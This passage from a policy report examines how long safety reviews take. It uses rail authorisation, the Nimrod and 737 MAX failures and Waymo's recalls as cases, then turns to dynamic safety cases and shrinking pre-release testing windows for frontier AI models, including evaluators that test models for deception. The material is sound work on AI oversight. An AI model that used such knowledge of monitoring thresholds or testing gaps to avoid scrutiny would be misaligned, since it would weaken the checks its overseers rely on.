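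The other 685 applications, about 137 a year, were for new or changed types. CER says ERA consistently takes five months over an authorisation, the legal maximum without an extension. At that pace, about 57 applications would be open at any one time. ERA can handle that many because it works on them in parallel and shares the assessment with national authorities. In Britain, too, ORR's *Safety certificates and safety authorisations* tells applicants to expect a decision in around four months, the full legal period, so a legal maximum can easily become the normal time when a case needs real assessment.

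The official deadline also covers only part of the wait. Citing a 2025 survey, CER says that getting authorisation to upgrade a train fitted with ERTMS, the European signalling and train control system, takes one to four years. That includes preparing the documents for the independent bodies that check the train before the regulator does. ERA's five months would be about 40% of the total in the quickest cases and 10% in the slowest. CER adds that the trains cannot carry passengers meanwhile, and that some of the independent bodies are so busy that they turn work away. If a law gave an AI regulator 30 days but required a report from an external evaluator first, developers might similarly have to queue for the evaluator.

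CER and UNIFE represent companies that would benefit from lighter checks, so they have reason to stress the delays. UNIFE wants tighter deadlines for the national authorities that contribute to ERA's decisions, with three weeks to check a file and three months to assess it. It also wants regulators to accept the independent bodies' certificates without assessing the same evidence again. This would save time but remove a chance to catch those bodies' mistakes.

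Staffing may limit how much the deadlines can be shortened. EU Reporter's *EU railways* describes an evaluation that found ERA's resources had not kept pace with its growing duties, putting its authorisation work under significant strain.

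## Nimrod and the Boeing 737 MAX: safety work under schedule pressure

A deadline can also come from a company's sales plans or a customer's budget. In 2006 the Royal Air Force (RAF) lost a Nimrod patrol aircraft to a mid-air fire, and in 2018 and 2019 two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed. Investigators blamed poor safety work for both the Nimrod and 737 MAX losses and described pressure on the people doing it. But that work took about four years for the Nimrod and five for the 737 MAX, so a simple shortage of time cannot explain either case.

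### How long it takes to certify an airliner

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves the design of American airliners. According to the FAA, certifying a new type of aircraft can take five to nine years. A manufacturer that changes an approved design can apply for an amended certificate instead, which typically takes three to five years.

The manufacturer supplies engineering data and safety assessments, runs ground and flight tests, and corrects the faults they reveal, according to the FAA's *How it Works*. The FAA checks the design against its rules, inspects prototypes and oversees the official flight tests. As with reactors, the total time therefore includes a lot of the company's own work.

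Under US rules, an application to certify a new type of airliner is valid for five years unless the FAA agrees at the start to a longer period, according to the copy of the regulations on CustomsMobile. If it expires, the manufacturer can file a new one. Unlike most of the offshore and railway deadlines, this limit puts pressure on the applicant.

The FAA has just over 1,300 engineers, inspectors, test pilots and other specialists to oversee nearly all American civil aircraft, engines and propellers. It therefore delegates some checks to approved employees of the manufacturers, so an engineer may check a design for the FAA while employed by the company that wants to sell it. The agency says that it has never let companies certify their own aircraft and that it stays directly involved with new technology.

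### The Nimrod safety case

The Nimrod was a maritime patrol aircraft based on the Comet, an early jet airliner. XV230, the Nimrod that caught fire, entered service in 1969. Work on a safety case for the fleet began in 2001, and new rules made safety cases compulsory for British military aircraft in 2002.

After the crash, the government asked Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister who specialised in aviation, to investigate, and he published his findings as *The Nimrod Review* (2009). According to its executive summary, reprinted in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, the manufacturer BAE Systems carried out the first two phases of the safety case, the Ministry of Defence's Nimrod project team did the third, and the defence company QinetiQ acted as independent adviser. The work ended in 2005 and cost £400,000, according to Aerossurance's *Loss of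 RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*.

At handover meetings in 2004, BAE Systems gave the project team and QinetiQ the impression that it had finished its part, although it had left 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified" (some were both). For many of these hazards, it had written only a vague recommendation for further work.

Haddon-Cave concluded that BAE Systems had deliberately kept the scale of the gaps from its customer. The customer's project team could have discovered them in the reports but did not read them carefully, and QinetiQ approved the work without reading any of the reports. In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, a speech to nuclear engineers, Haddon-Cave (2017) recalled that the sign-off took place during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon. BAE Systems later accepted full responsibility for failings in how it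 had applied its own procedures (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *Statement in response to Haddon-Cave Report into loss of Nimrod XV230*).

H73, the risk of a fire around a hot-air duct low in the fuselage, was one of the hazards BAE Systems had left open and unclassified. The duct could reach 400 degrees, fuel could leak or overflow nearby, and the compartment had no fire suppression system. After the handover, the project team reviewed the outstanding hazards and rated H73 "tolerable".

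On September 2, 2006, XV230 refuelled from a tanker during a mission over Afghanistan. Eleven minutes later the crew received fire and smoke warnings, and soon afterwards the aircraft exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Haddon-Cave thought fuel had most likely overflowed during refuelling and caught fire on the duct. The safety case had therefore listed the hazard that destroyed the aircraft but did not include a proper assessment of it. Haddon-Cave concluded that a competent safety case would have prevented the loss. According to Army Technology, George Baber, who had led the project team, told the inquest there had been mistakes in a hazard assessment that could have identified the fault.

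According to Haddon-Cave, BAE Systems rushed its phases of the safety case and cut corners, but it also planned and managed them badly. The rush may explain why work on so many hazards was unfinished at the handover, but not why the company presented the work as complete or why neither the project team nor QinetiQ noticed.

The ministry's logistics organisation was also trying to cut its costs by 20% in five years, and reorganisations distracted its staff from airworthiness. One former senior officer told the review that by 2004 "you had to be on top of your budget" to get ahead. The ministry had a fairly junior person manage the safety case without enough supervision.

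Delay contributed to the accident too. Haddon-Cave thought XV230 would probably have left service before September 2006 if its replacement, the Nimrod MRA4, had arrived on time. A slow programme can keep people relying on an older, more dangerous product, so a longer review may not always be the safer choice.

Haddon-Cave wanted the ministry to keep safety cases but make them shorter, write them itself instead of paying contractors, and give flight and maintenance crews a major role. He did not ask for longer reviews. Nobody at RAF Kinloss, the Nimrod's home base, had worked on the original safety case, and very few people there knew it existed. He also proposed renaming safety cases "risk cases", so that authors would look for dangers instead of setting out to show the aircraft was safe. The government set up a new regulator for military aviation in April 2010, six months after he reported.

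### The 737 MAX

The FAA checked the MAX against detailed rules, and Boeing assessed the safety of individual systems as part of that process, but the aircraft had no safety case in the British sense. Most of the dates below come from the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020).

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1967 | The FAA certifies the first 737 |
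| January 2012 | Boeing applies for certification of the MAX |
| March 8, 2017 | The FAA grants an amended certificate |
| May 2017 | Malindo Air, a Malaysian airline, flies the first passengers |
| October 29, 2018 | Lion Air flight 610 crashes, killing all 189 people on board |
| March 10, 2019 | Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashes, killing all 157 people on board |
| March 13, 2019 | The FAA grounds the MAX |
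| November 18, 2020 | The FAA allows the MAX to fly again |

Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX took 62 months, slightly more than the usual maximum for an amended certificate. The grounding lasted 20 months in the United States, about a third as long as certification, and longer in some other countries.

### How an old certificate narrowed the review

The MAX was the 12th derivative of a design from 1967. Under the rules for changed products, the FAA focuses on the new parts and the parts they affect. It can also excuse the manufacturer from newer requirements that would be impractical to meet. Boeing used such an exception to keep an older cockpit warning system instead of installing the kind required on new designs.

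The FAA based the MAX's certificate on that of its predecessor, the 737NG. When a regulator compares each version mainly with the one before, a design can become very different from the original without anyone reviewing it as a whole. Australia's offshore rules guard against this by counting a series of modifications together.

Boeing also had a commercial reason to present the changes as small. One of its design objectives was that pilots who already flew the 737 could move to the MAX without simulator training, which would save airlines money. A major new system could have put that objective at risk. The House committee describes a plan at Boeing to play down new flight control software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), and says that references to it were removed from pilots' material.

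### How MCAS grew

The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and in some conditions they tended to push its nose up. The MCAS software countered this by moving the horizontal part of the tail to bring the nose down. Boeing's first version acted only in sharp manoeuvres at high speed. It needed signals of both a high g-force and a steep angle between the wing and the oncoming air, and it could move the tail by up to 0.6 degrees at a time.

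Flight tests in 2016 showed that the aircraft's handling also needed correcting at low speed. Boeing extended MCAS to those conditions, removed the g-force requirement and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees, about four times the original figure. A single faulty angle sensor could now trigger the software repeatedly. This happened in both crashes, according to WHYY's *Congressional inquiry faults Boeing and FAA failures for deadly 737 Max plane*, and the pilots eventually could not pull out of the dives.

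Boeing made this change about four years into the review and a year before certification. The Transportation Department's inspector general reported in 2020 that Boeing had not given the FAA certification documents detailing the change. The FAA points out that its experts tested MCAS in flight. Its flight-test staff knew about the change, but key certification engineers and the people who approved pilot training, who were responsible for judging it, said they did not.

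In safety-case terms, this was a material change and should have led to a new assessment. Congress later told the FAA to revise its procedures for amended certificates. Applicants must now list all the new systems and intended changes they know of in one document at the start, according to the legal notes on CustomsMobile. Such a list might have drawn attention to MCAS, but not to a redesign that Boeing decided on four years later. Applicants can still make further changes, though they also have a separate duty to disclose safety-critical information.

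### What the House committee found about the schedule

The committee investigated for 18 months, collecting an estimated 600,000 pages of records and holding two dozen official interviews. Its summary, reprinted in Plane & Pilot's *House Transportation Committee Slams Boeing And FAA In 737 Max Debacle*, described "tremendous financial pressure" on Boeing to compete with the Airbus A320neo. The committee found that this pressure led to extensive efforts to cut costs, keep the programme on schedule and avoid slowing the production line.

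The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure blamed the crashes partly on the schedule, but also on engineers' faulty assumptions, a lack of openness among Boeing's managers and grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA. Democratic staff wrote the report. Boeing and the FAA both suggested that the certification had complied with the rules. The committee replied that if a compliant aircraft model could crash twice in five months, the rules needed to be fixed.

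Boeing also had more than four years to act on at least one warning before the 737 MAX was certified. In 2012 one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to an MCAS failure in a simulator, and he judged the result catastrophic. Boeing continued to assume that airline pilots would react within about four seconds.

### Lack of time and other explanations

| Explanation | Nimrod | 737 MAX |
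|---|---|---|
| Lack of time | BAE Systems rushed its phases, though the whole job took about four years | Boeing was determined to keep to its schedule, though certification took 62 months |
| Poor competence | The project team rated a catastrophic fire risk as tolerable | Boeing relied on one sensor and misjudged how quickly pilots would react |
| Weak independence | BAE Systems was assessing a design that its own predecessors had made, and QinetiQ approved the work unread | Boeing employees did some of the FAA's checks, and the committee found the FAA too close to the company |
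| Trust in an old design | Those involved assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" after 30 years of flying | The FAA reviewed the MAX as a change to an aircraft it had already approved |

Lack of time looks like the weakest of the four explanations in the Nimrod case. After BAE Systems handed over its work, the project team reviewed the open items, including the fatal hazard, and still reached the wrong answer about it. QinetiQ would have needed far less than a year to read the reports, and anyone who got as far as the list of hazards would almost certainly have noticed that so many entries were unfinished.

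The assumption that the aircraft was safe probably did more damage than schedule pressure. It turned the safety case into what Haddon-Cave called a paperwork exercise, and people who expect to find no problems have little reason to use extra time well. In November 2004, the year of the handover, a hot-air duct ruptured on another Nimrod, which was evidence against the assumption and which Haddon-Cave thought should have been a "wake up call".

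Similar problems had already appeared on the railways. Lord Cullen, who had led the Piper Alpha inquiry, also led the inquiry into the 1999 train crash at Ladbroke Grove in London. According to Haddon-Cave, witnesses told Cullen that outside consultants wrote safety cases that staff did not understand, and that auditors checked paperwork but not what happened in practice. More time would not have resolved these complaints, which were about who did the work and why.

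Time matters more for the MAX because the dangerous change came late. Reassessing MCAS fully in 2016 could have delayed certification and reopened the question of whether pilots needed simulator training. But an extra year would have helped only if Boeing had told the right people at the FAA about the redesign and they had been willing to demand changes. To strengthen the independence of manufacturers' employees who work on its behalf, the FAA has required manufacturers since 2022 to investigate and report any interference with them.

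The four explanations also affect one another. A manager with a deadline has a reason to assume that an old design is safe and to avoid a reviewer who might question it. Budget cuts can leave a junior person in charge of work that needs an expert. Schedule pressure may therefore do much of its harm indirectly, by making people less willing to raise safety questions even when they have time to.

### What two accidents can show

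Investigators studied these aircraft because people died in them. To measure how much a rushed review raises the risk of an accident, researchers would also need to study rushed projects that ended safely and unhurried ones that failed. Pressure to finish is so common that finding it after an accident proves little. If 90% of large engineering projects faced it and it had no effect on safety, investigators of two unrelated accidents would still find it in both 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9). Hindsight makes the problem worse, because an email about a deadline looks more sinister after a crash.

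The Nimrod and 737 MAX cases show that a review can last for years while the most dangerous item gets very little attention. Anyone judging a review of a frontier model should ask how many known hazards were still unresolved when the reviewer signed off, and what the developer changed after the main tests. Both questions would have exposed serious problems in these two cases. A regulator cannot use the cases, or reports of rushed testing at AI companies, to work out how many weeks a review needs or how much danger each lost week adds.

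Better evidence might come from the armed forces, which sometimes have to field equipment quickly to meet an unexpected threat. Cant and Mahony write in *Urgent Operational Requirements* that such demands can accelerate and perhaps curtail the normal development process. Researchers could compare the accident records of urgent and ordinary projects within the same force. They would have to account for urgent equipment often going straight to a war zone, where accidents are more likely however carefully it was reviewed.

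## Driverless cars and agile development: updating the case with each release

Boeing redesigned MCAS once, late in a five-year certification. Many software companies change their products every few weeks, and any of those changes could require a new safety assessment.

Most of these companies use some form of agile development, in which a team builds software in short rounds, often of two to four weeks, and revises its plan after each one. Users of Scrum, the best-known agile method, call the rounds sprints. DevOps (development and operations) extends the cycle to software already in use. The people who write the software also help release and monitor it, and automated tools build and test each version.

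A safety case written once at the end of development does not fit this way of working, because development continues after each release. If a review took three months, the software could be several versions newer by the time the reviewer decided. Late changes also take a lot of work under traditional safety standards. IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, requires an impact analysis when a change affects an earlier stage of development. According to *Practitioners' Perspectives on Change Impact Analysis for Safety-Critical Software* (2016), the developer has to work out which software modules the change affects and which earlier safety work to repeat. A team that releases software every two weeks would have to do this continually.

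Continuous assurance means keeping a safety case up to date as the product changes, instead of writing it once before release.

### Tracing one change through a safety case

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, released new software on August 20, 2025 that later made some of its cars drive past stopped school buses. Waymo explained the fault in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator. The software already had features to keep the cars from delaying buses and other priority vehicles. The August release changed how the software predicted other road users' behavior. With the new predictions, it sometimes treated a Waymo car waiting for a school bus as an obstruction, and the car drove on while the bus's red lights were still flashing.

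The filing does not describe how Waymo checked the change before release. Under continuous assurance, the work would go roughly like this:

1. **Link each claim to its evidence.** One claim is that the car stays stopped for a school bus with flashing lights. The evidence includes simulated encounters and records from the road. The developer links the claim to every part of the software it depends on, including the priority-vehicle features and the predictions they use.
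2. **Detect which claims the change affects.** When an engineer replaces the prediction method, a tool follows the links and marks every claim that depends on predictions.
3. **Rerun only the tests behind those claims.** The team repeats the school bus simulations but keeps its existing evidence on, say, the brakes.
4. **Have a person approve the result.** Someone who understands the argument decides whether the claims still hold and whether the old tests are still the right ones.

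Finding the claims that a release affects is the hardest part. The August release did not introduce the priority-vehicle features, so a tool that looked only at edited code could have missed the school bus claim. Even with the right links, the tests would have caught the fault only if they included situations where the car seemed to be in the way. A missing link makes the old case look more reusable than it is, so the review is shorter than it should be.

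Waymo found the first known incident by monitoring its cars. On September 22, shortly after the company had deployed the release widely, a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then passed it. Engineers identified the cause in October while investigating a rise in such events. On October 30 a safety committee decided to issue a fix outside the normal release schedule. Waymo tested it, began installing it on November 5 and finished on November 17. Validation therefore took at most six days, but 89 days passed between the date of the faulty release and the last car's update. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions from the fault.

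Waymo cars continued to pass school buses after the fix. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the Austin school district counted five more incidents after the updates, but that Waymo considered its fixes sufficient and declined Texas authorities' request to suspend service in school districts. On January 12, 2026, eight weeks after the last update, a Waymo car passed an Austin bus that was picking up students, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

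In November 2026 NHTSA opened a formal investigation into whether the fix had been adequate. Most of the incidents it knew of had happened after Waymo said the fix was complete, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Waymo replied that it had received no school bus citations since March, according to St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (2026). The later incidents may have had other causes, which is partly what NHTSA is investigating. Passing the tests for one known cause does not show that the car stops for school buses in general.

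### How Waymo approves a release

Waymo reviews safety-relevant software updates, new service areas and new vehicle types against the same criteria, according to Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025). The company itself decides which updates are safety-relevant. Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues (2025), in *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*, set out the twelve criteria:

| Criterion | What Waymo looks at |
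|---|---|
| System safety | Whether engineers have analysed the hazards and reduced those above the risk target |
| Cybersecurity | Known weaknesses, how hard they are to exploit and how much harm could follow |
| Verification and validation | Whether the system passes the tests attached to each requirement |
| Collision avoidance testing | How the car handles conflicts that other road users start, compared with a reference driver |
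| Predicted collision risk | Expected crashes per million miles at each level of severity, compared with human drivers |
| Impeded progress | Improper stops, stranded cars and slow driving |
| Rules of the road | Performance in traffic-law tests and expected rates of violations |
| Vulnerable road users | Behaviour near pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists |
| High severity | Performance in situations that could cause serious injury, and how often new ones turn up |
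| Conservative severity estimates | Bugs, judged by the worst harm they could plausibly cause |
| Risk management | Risks that remain above "very low", and whether staff resolve them on time |
| Field safety | Monitoring of cars in service, and the ability to suspend some or all of them |

The school bus fault involved two of these criteria that can conflict. A car that never blocks traffic does well on impeded progress, but the law sometimes requires a car to block traffic. The software could pass a separate test of each criterion without showing which one it prioritizes when it cannot satisfy both.

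Each criterion has an owner at Waymo, who writes a report on the new release and presents it to senior staff. A steering committee drafts a recommendation, and a Safety Board makes the decision. The board approves the targets before each evaluation begins, so nobody can quietly lower them after seeing the results. According to *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, 2023), missing a target delays approval. But the board weighs the criteria together, with no formal ranking, which leaves room for judgement. Waymo has not published the targets in these papers, so outsiders cannot tell how strict the targets are.

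The board decides both whether and how to release the software. It can exclude driving in dense fog, cap the fleet's mileage, divide that mileage between cities and install the software on a few cars at a time. Waymo can start with a small release and expand it as it gathers evidence. OpenAI's 13-day limited preview of GPT-5.6 was similar in form, though a small group of users can still do a lot of harm with a dangerous model.

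Waymo also saves time by separating the safety case from the release review. In the case, the company argues that its approval procedure reliably keeps risk acceptable, both at first and as the software changes. For each new release, staff apply the procedure and write new reports, but they do not have to rebuild the whole argument. Certified safety experts who did not develop the procedure lead the team that writes the case, and another internal reviewer checks it for bias.

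This makes frequent releases manageable, but safety then depends heavily on the procedure, and a flaw in it could affect every release until someone notices. The people who approve the software also work for the company that wants to release it. In 2021 Waymo proposed that manufacturers certify their own safety cases as a first step in regulation.

### Reusing data from earlier releases

The evidence for a release combines tests of the new version with road data from earlier versions that behave similarly enough. Waymo needs the older data because serious crashes are rare. If a type of crash happens at a rate of λ per mile, the chance of driving m miles without one is e^(−λm), which falls to 5% when m is about 3/λ. To show with 95% confidence that a type of crash happens less than once in 100 million miles, a fleet would have to drive about 300 million miles without one. At five million miles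 a week, that would take 60 weeks, and Waymo would probably have replaced the software several times by then.

Using older data shortens the wait, but someone has to judge whether it still applies, which can be hard. Road data from versions before the August 2025 release would have supported the claim that the cars stayed stopped for school buses, but the new prediction method in that release made the data misleading.

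### How quickly Waymo changed its cars

Favarò and colleagues give neither a release interval nor a review time. Waymo (2023) wrote that a single update could sometimes solve a problem that had been difficult "just a couple of weeks ago", which suggests frequent updates but not a regular schedule. Three NHTSA filings give firmer dates. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) covers collisions with gates and chains, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) covers flooded roads, and *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) covers freeway construction zones.

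| Problem | Early event in the filing | Driving restrictions | Software fix on the road | Days to update the fleet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gates and chains | December 4, 2022 | None listed | November 7 to December 26, 2024 | 49 |
| School buses | September 22, 2025 | None listed | November 5 to 17, 2025 | 12 |
| Flooded roads | April 20, 2026 | Same day | Still in development when Waymo filed in May | Not applicable |
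| Freeway construction zones | April 11, 2026 | After April 20, and again from May 19 | June 16 to 29, 2026 | 13 |

Waymo made urgent fixes across its fleet in about two weeks, while the ordinary release for gates and chains took seven weeks. All of these releases were connected with a recall, so they may not represent Waymo's normal pace.

Restricting where the cars could drive was much faster than changing their software. After a car drove into floodwater, Waymo used weather controls and map changes the same day to keep its other cars away from similar roads. A frontier developer that runs a model on its own computers can likewise switch off a feature or return to an older model within hours, but it cannot do this for copies that people have already downloaded.

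The freeway problem took longer. Waymo restricted freeway driving in April, after six events in Phoenix, and lifted the restrictions once it had improved how cars learned of planned closures. On May 18 seven cars entered closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area, and the company restricted freeway driving again the next day. The Safety Board asked for more information on June 1 and decided on a recall a week later. Waymo accepted 37 days without part of its service while engineers worked on the cause, and began returning cars to freeways on June 25.

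The problems continued after that fix too. On November 11, California's motor vehicle department changed Waymo's permit to keep its driverless cars off freeways after repeated incidents in work zones (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). The department considered the cars an "imminent hazard" (Kelety, 2026, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*). Waymo then paused freeway rides in all its markets. Days later, it issued two more recalls, over closed freeway lanes and places where people direct traffic by hand (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways*).

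NHTSA opened a preliminary investigation into the school bus incidents in October 2025, before Waymo installed the fix, as Claims Journal reports. But its formal investigation of the fix began almost a year after Waymo had updated the last car. By then the company had collected a lot of road data, which gave the regulator better evidence than any test before release could have provided. Waiting for that evidence meant that cars kept passing school buses.

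### Studies of agile safety work

Agile safety work has spread well beyond cars. *Safety-Critical Systems and Agile Development* (2018) collects literature on aircraft software, railways, medical devices and petrochemicals. But researchers have mostly studied how people do the work, and seldom whether the products had fewer accidents.

SafeScrum is a version of Scrum designed around IEC 61508. Teams plan safety work in each sprint, and auditors inspect the product and the process repeatedly during development, so less review remains when the software is ready. *Challenges of Scaled Agile for Safety-Critical Systems* (2019) compares SafeScrum with a similar method, R-Scrum, and draws on a focus group with three industry experts. It finds that neither method offers guidance on dividing safety work between teams. This is a serious gap for a frontier developer, where different groups train the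 model, build its safeguards and test it.

*An Exploratory Study on Applying a Scrum Development Process for Safety-Critical Systems* (Wang, Ramadani and Wagner, 2017) describes a student project that tried another variant, S-Scrum. S-Scrum adds a safety analysis that looks for dangerous interactions between parts of a system, the kind of problem Waymo had with school buses. In the first stage, S-Scrum helped make each release safe but was less agile than ordinary Scrum. The researchers identified six difficulties, including time pressure when setting safety requirements. They then added an internal and an external safety expert, regular safety meetings and a lighter safety plan, and found that both safety and agility improved. A project by students without a regulator or paying customers is weak evidence about industry, but the result suggests that some of the delay comes from poor organisation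 rather than the safety work itself.

Companies seem to have traced the effects of a change mostly by hand, at least until recently. In 2016 Jose Luis de la Vara and colleagues published a survey on how companies work out which safety evidence a change affects, with 97 valid responses from 28 countries and 16 industries. Respondents most often did the analysis entirely manually, and the problem they reported most was a lack of good tools.

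*Practitioners' Perspectives on Change Impact Analysis for Safety-Critical Software* draws on 14 interviews with engineers in Sweden and India at a maker of industrial control systems. The engineers estimated that they spent 50 to 100 hours a year on this analysis, or between one and three working weeks each, although the load varied a lot between phases of a project. That is manageable for a company with a few large releases a year. Both studies are ten years old, and AI tools can now read code and draft updates much faster, but someone still has to check that no link is missing.

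### Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI

*Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), by Carmen Cârlan and colleagues, proposes applying continuous assurance to frontier models. The proposed system has two main parts, both taken from work on driverless cars. The developer writes the argument in a form that software can check against the current state of the product, and attaches safety performance indicators to the claims. An indicator is a measurement with a threshold, and if the measurement crosses the threshold, the claim may no longer hold.

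Cârlan and colleagues demonstrate the system on the cyber safety case by Goemans and colleagues, in which a developer argues that its model cannot give a novice the skills of a security apprentice. One possible indicator is the model's score on hacking exercises, with the apprentice's score as the threshold. Another is the number of confirmed attacks in which a novice relied on the model, with a threshold of zero. If a new prompting technique raises the model's score above the apprentice's, the software marks the claim about the exercises and every broader claim that depends on it. People then have to find new evidence, add safeguards or restrict the model.

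The update is only partly automatic, because people still revise the argument and make the decision. Cârlan and colleagues stress that the first version of the case has to be right. If it leaves out a risk, no indicator will reveal it. Nimrod's safety case had a similar weakness. It listed the fatal hazard, but nobody had assessed that hazard properly.

Thresholds also create work for reviewers. Suppose a case has 50 independent indicators, each with a 1% chance of a false alarm on any release. The chance of at least one false alarm per release is 1 − 0.99^50, or about 39%. At Anthropic's pace of twelve releases between February and November 2026, reviewers would investigate false alarms on roughly five of them. Looser thresholds would save time but miss more real problems. Waymo's practice of fixing targets in advance matters because a developer in a hurry has a reason to loosen them. Some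 regulators go further and approve plans for changes in advance.

### When the developer trains a new model

Continuous assurance saves the most time when a developer can show that parts of the product have not changed. Training changes the numerical weights throughout a model, and nobody can reliably trace a particular skill to specific weights. So after a new training run, the developer has to assume that every claim about the model's abilities or behaviour is affected.

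Some of the case can still carry over. The outline of the argument, the human baselines and the test questions may remain useful. Evidence about the company's security may too, if the same controls protect the new model. Even if the filter that blocks dangerous requests is unchanged, the developer still has to test it with the new model, which might give more dangerous answers to requests the filter misses. Records of how people used the old model are weak evidence about the new one.

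The argument itself may also fail. If a new model exceeds the apprentice's score, the developer can no longer argue that the model isn't capable enough to be dangerous, and must argue instead that safeguards keep it safe. Writing that argument is more like building a new case than updating the old one.

Waymo's experience gives some reason for optimism because its reviewers test the whole system, on the road and in simulation, as well as considering which components changed. They compare the system's expected crashes per million miles with those of human drivers and earlier releases. A frontier developer can similarly run its full set of tests on a newly trained model and compare the scores. It can automate much of this work without tracing the cause of each difference.

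But driving is a narrower task than most of what people do with a frontier model. Waymo has years of road data, knows which streets its cars will use and can compare their crash rates with those of human drivers. A general-purpose model can gain a skill its developer has no test for, and there may be no human baseline for the harm it could do. Even for driving, Waymo's reviews missed the faults with school buses and construction zones.

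For a newly trained model, then, continuous assurance mainly saves writing, and most of the testing still has to be done. In the earlier illustration, a full review takes six weeks, checking the reused parts takes half a week and a new model arrives every four weeks. One review team can keep up only if 6(1 − s) + 0.5 is no more than 4, where s is the share of the review that carries over, so s must be at least 42%. A change to a filter or a user interface would easily reach 42%, but a newly trained model might not, especially if it had crossed a threshold that the old argument depended on.

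## Testing time before release: OpenAI from GPT-4 to GPT-6, with other developers compared

Developers must repeat most tests on each newly trained model, so the time available for testing limits how much evidence a safety case can contain. OpenAI reportedly tested GPT-4 for six months before releasing it in 2023. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, reportedly had about three days with GPT-6 Astra in 2026. The second figure covers only one outside organisation's access, so these figures alone don't show how far testing time has shrunk.

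### Total safety work, external access and time with the final model

Total safety work is everything a developer does to make a model safe, from filtering the training data to the last tests. External access is the period when people outside the company can use some version of the model. Time with the final model starts when the developer finishes the version it will release, so it is usually the shortest of the three.

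OpenAI released GPT-4o on May 13, 2024. According to miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, outside red teamers, who try to make a model misbehave, had used successive versions since early March, about ten weeks before the launch. They continued until late June. OpenAI's own staff ran the main tests for catastrophic risks in a single week. Testing time for GPT-4o can therefore be given as nearly four months, ten weeks or one week, depending on which tests are counted and whether testing after the launch is included.

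The one-week figure comes from a 2024 Washington Post article reprinted by the Sun Journal. Three people familiar with the matter said that members of the safety team felt pressured to meet a launch date set by OpenAI's leaders, and one of the three said, "We basically failed at the process." The company had invited employees to a launch party before these tests began.

A representative of the team that ran the tests agreed that they took one week. He said this was enough time to complete them, but called the timing "squeezed" and said the team decided afterwards not to work that way again. A spokesperson said OpenAI had not cut corners and would allow more time in future. Employees had expected GPT-4o to pass, and the article mentions no danger that the tests missed.

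The team had saved time by preparing. It held practice runs in the weeks before the model was ready and booked human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. It also agreed with OpenAI's leaders that if the tests found anything alarming, the company would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. This fallback made it easier to reject the new version without cancelling the launch.

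Review time shrank too. The team warned OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, which studies the test results and advises the company's leaders, that it would have little time to do so.

### Testing windows from 2023 to 2026

The table lists tests by people outside the developer. Most of the figures come from miclchen, who compiled them from system cards and evaluators' reports with the help of Claude Opus 4.6 and spot-checked the results. The three-day figure for GPT-6 Astra comes from MindStudio, an AI software company, not from Apollo or OpenAI. A model marked "unknown" may still have been tested, and its developer may have published a figure.

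METR is a nonprofit that studies whether AI systems could cause catastrophes by acting on their own. SecureBio tests for biological risks. AISI is the UK's AI Security Institute, and CAISI is its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

| Model | Release | Outside tester | Time before release | Version tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Mar 14, 2023 | Invited experts | Unknown | Unknown |
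| GPT-4o | May 13, 2024 | Red teamers | About 10 weeks | Versions from several stages of training |
| o1-preview | Sep 12, 2024 | METR | 6 days | Unknown |
| GPT-4.5 | Feb 27, 2025 | METR | 7 days | Earlier checkpoint |
| o3 | Apr 16, 2025 | METR | 15 days (OpenAI) or 3 weeks (METR) | Earlier checkpoints |
| GPT-5 | Aug 7, 2025 | METR | Access from 4 weeks before; 3 weeks of work | First checkpoint on July 10; later ones unknown |
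| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | Nov 19, 2025 | METR | 2 weeks | First checkpoint on November 4; later ones unknown |
| GPT-5.5 | Apr 23, 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days | Two pre-release checkpoints |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Jun 26, 2026 | METR | Unknown | Final checkpoint |
| GPT-6 Astra | Sep 3, 2026 | Apollo | About 3 days | Unknown |
| GPT-6 Astra | Sep 3, 2026 | AISI | Unknown | Unknown |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Feb 24, 2025 | METR | About 1 week of work | Unknown |
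| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Sep 29, 2025 | AISI | Under 1 week | Early snapshot |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Sep 29, 2025 | Apollo | Under 1 week | Unknown |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Nov 24, 2025 | AISI | 8 days | Unknown |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Nov 24, 2025 | CAISI | 1 week | Unknown |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Feb 5, 2026 | AISI | 3 working days | Unknown |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Feb 5, 2026 | CAISI | 1 week | Unknown |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Feb 5, 2026 | Apollo | Unknown | Checkpoints from January 24 and 26 |
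| Claude Opus 5.5 | Sep 22, 2026 | METR | Unknown | Unknown |
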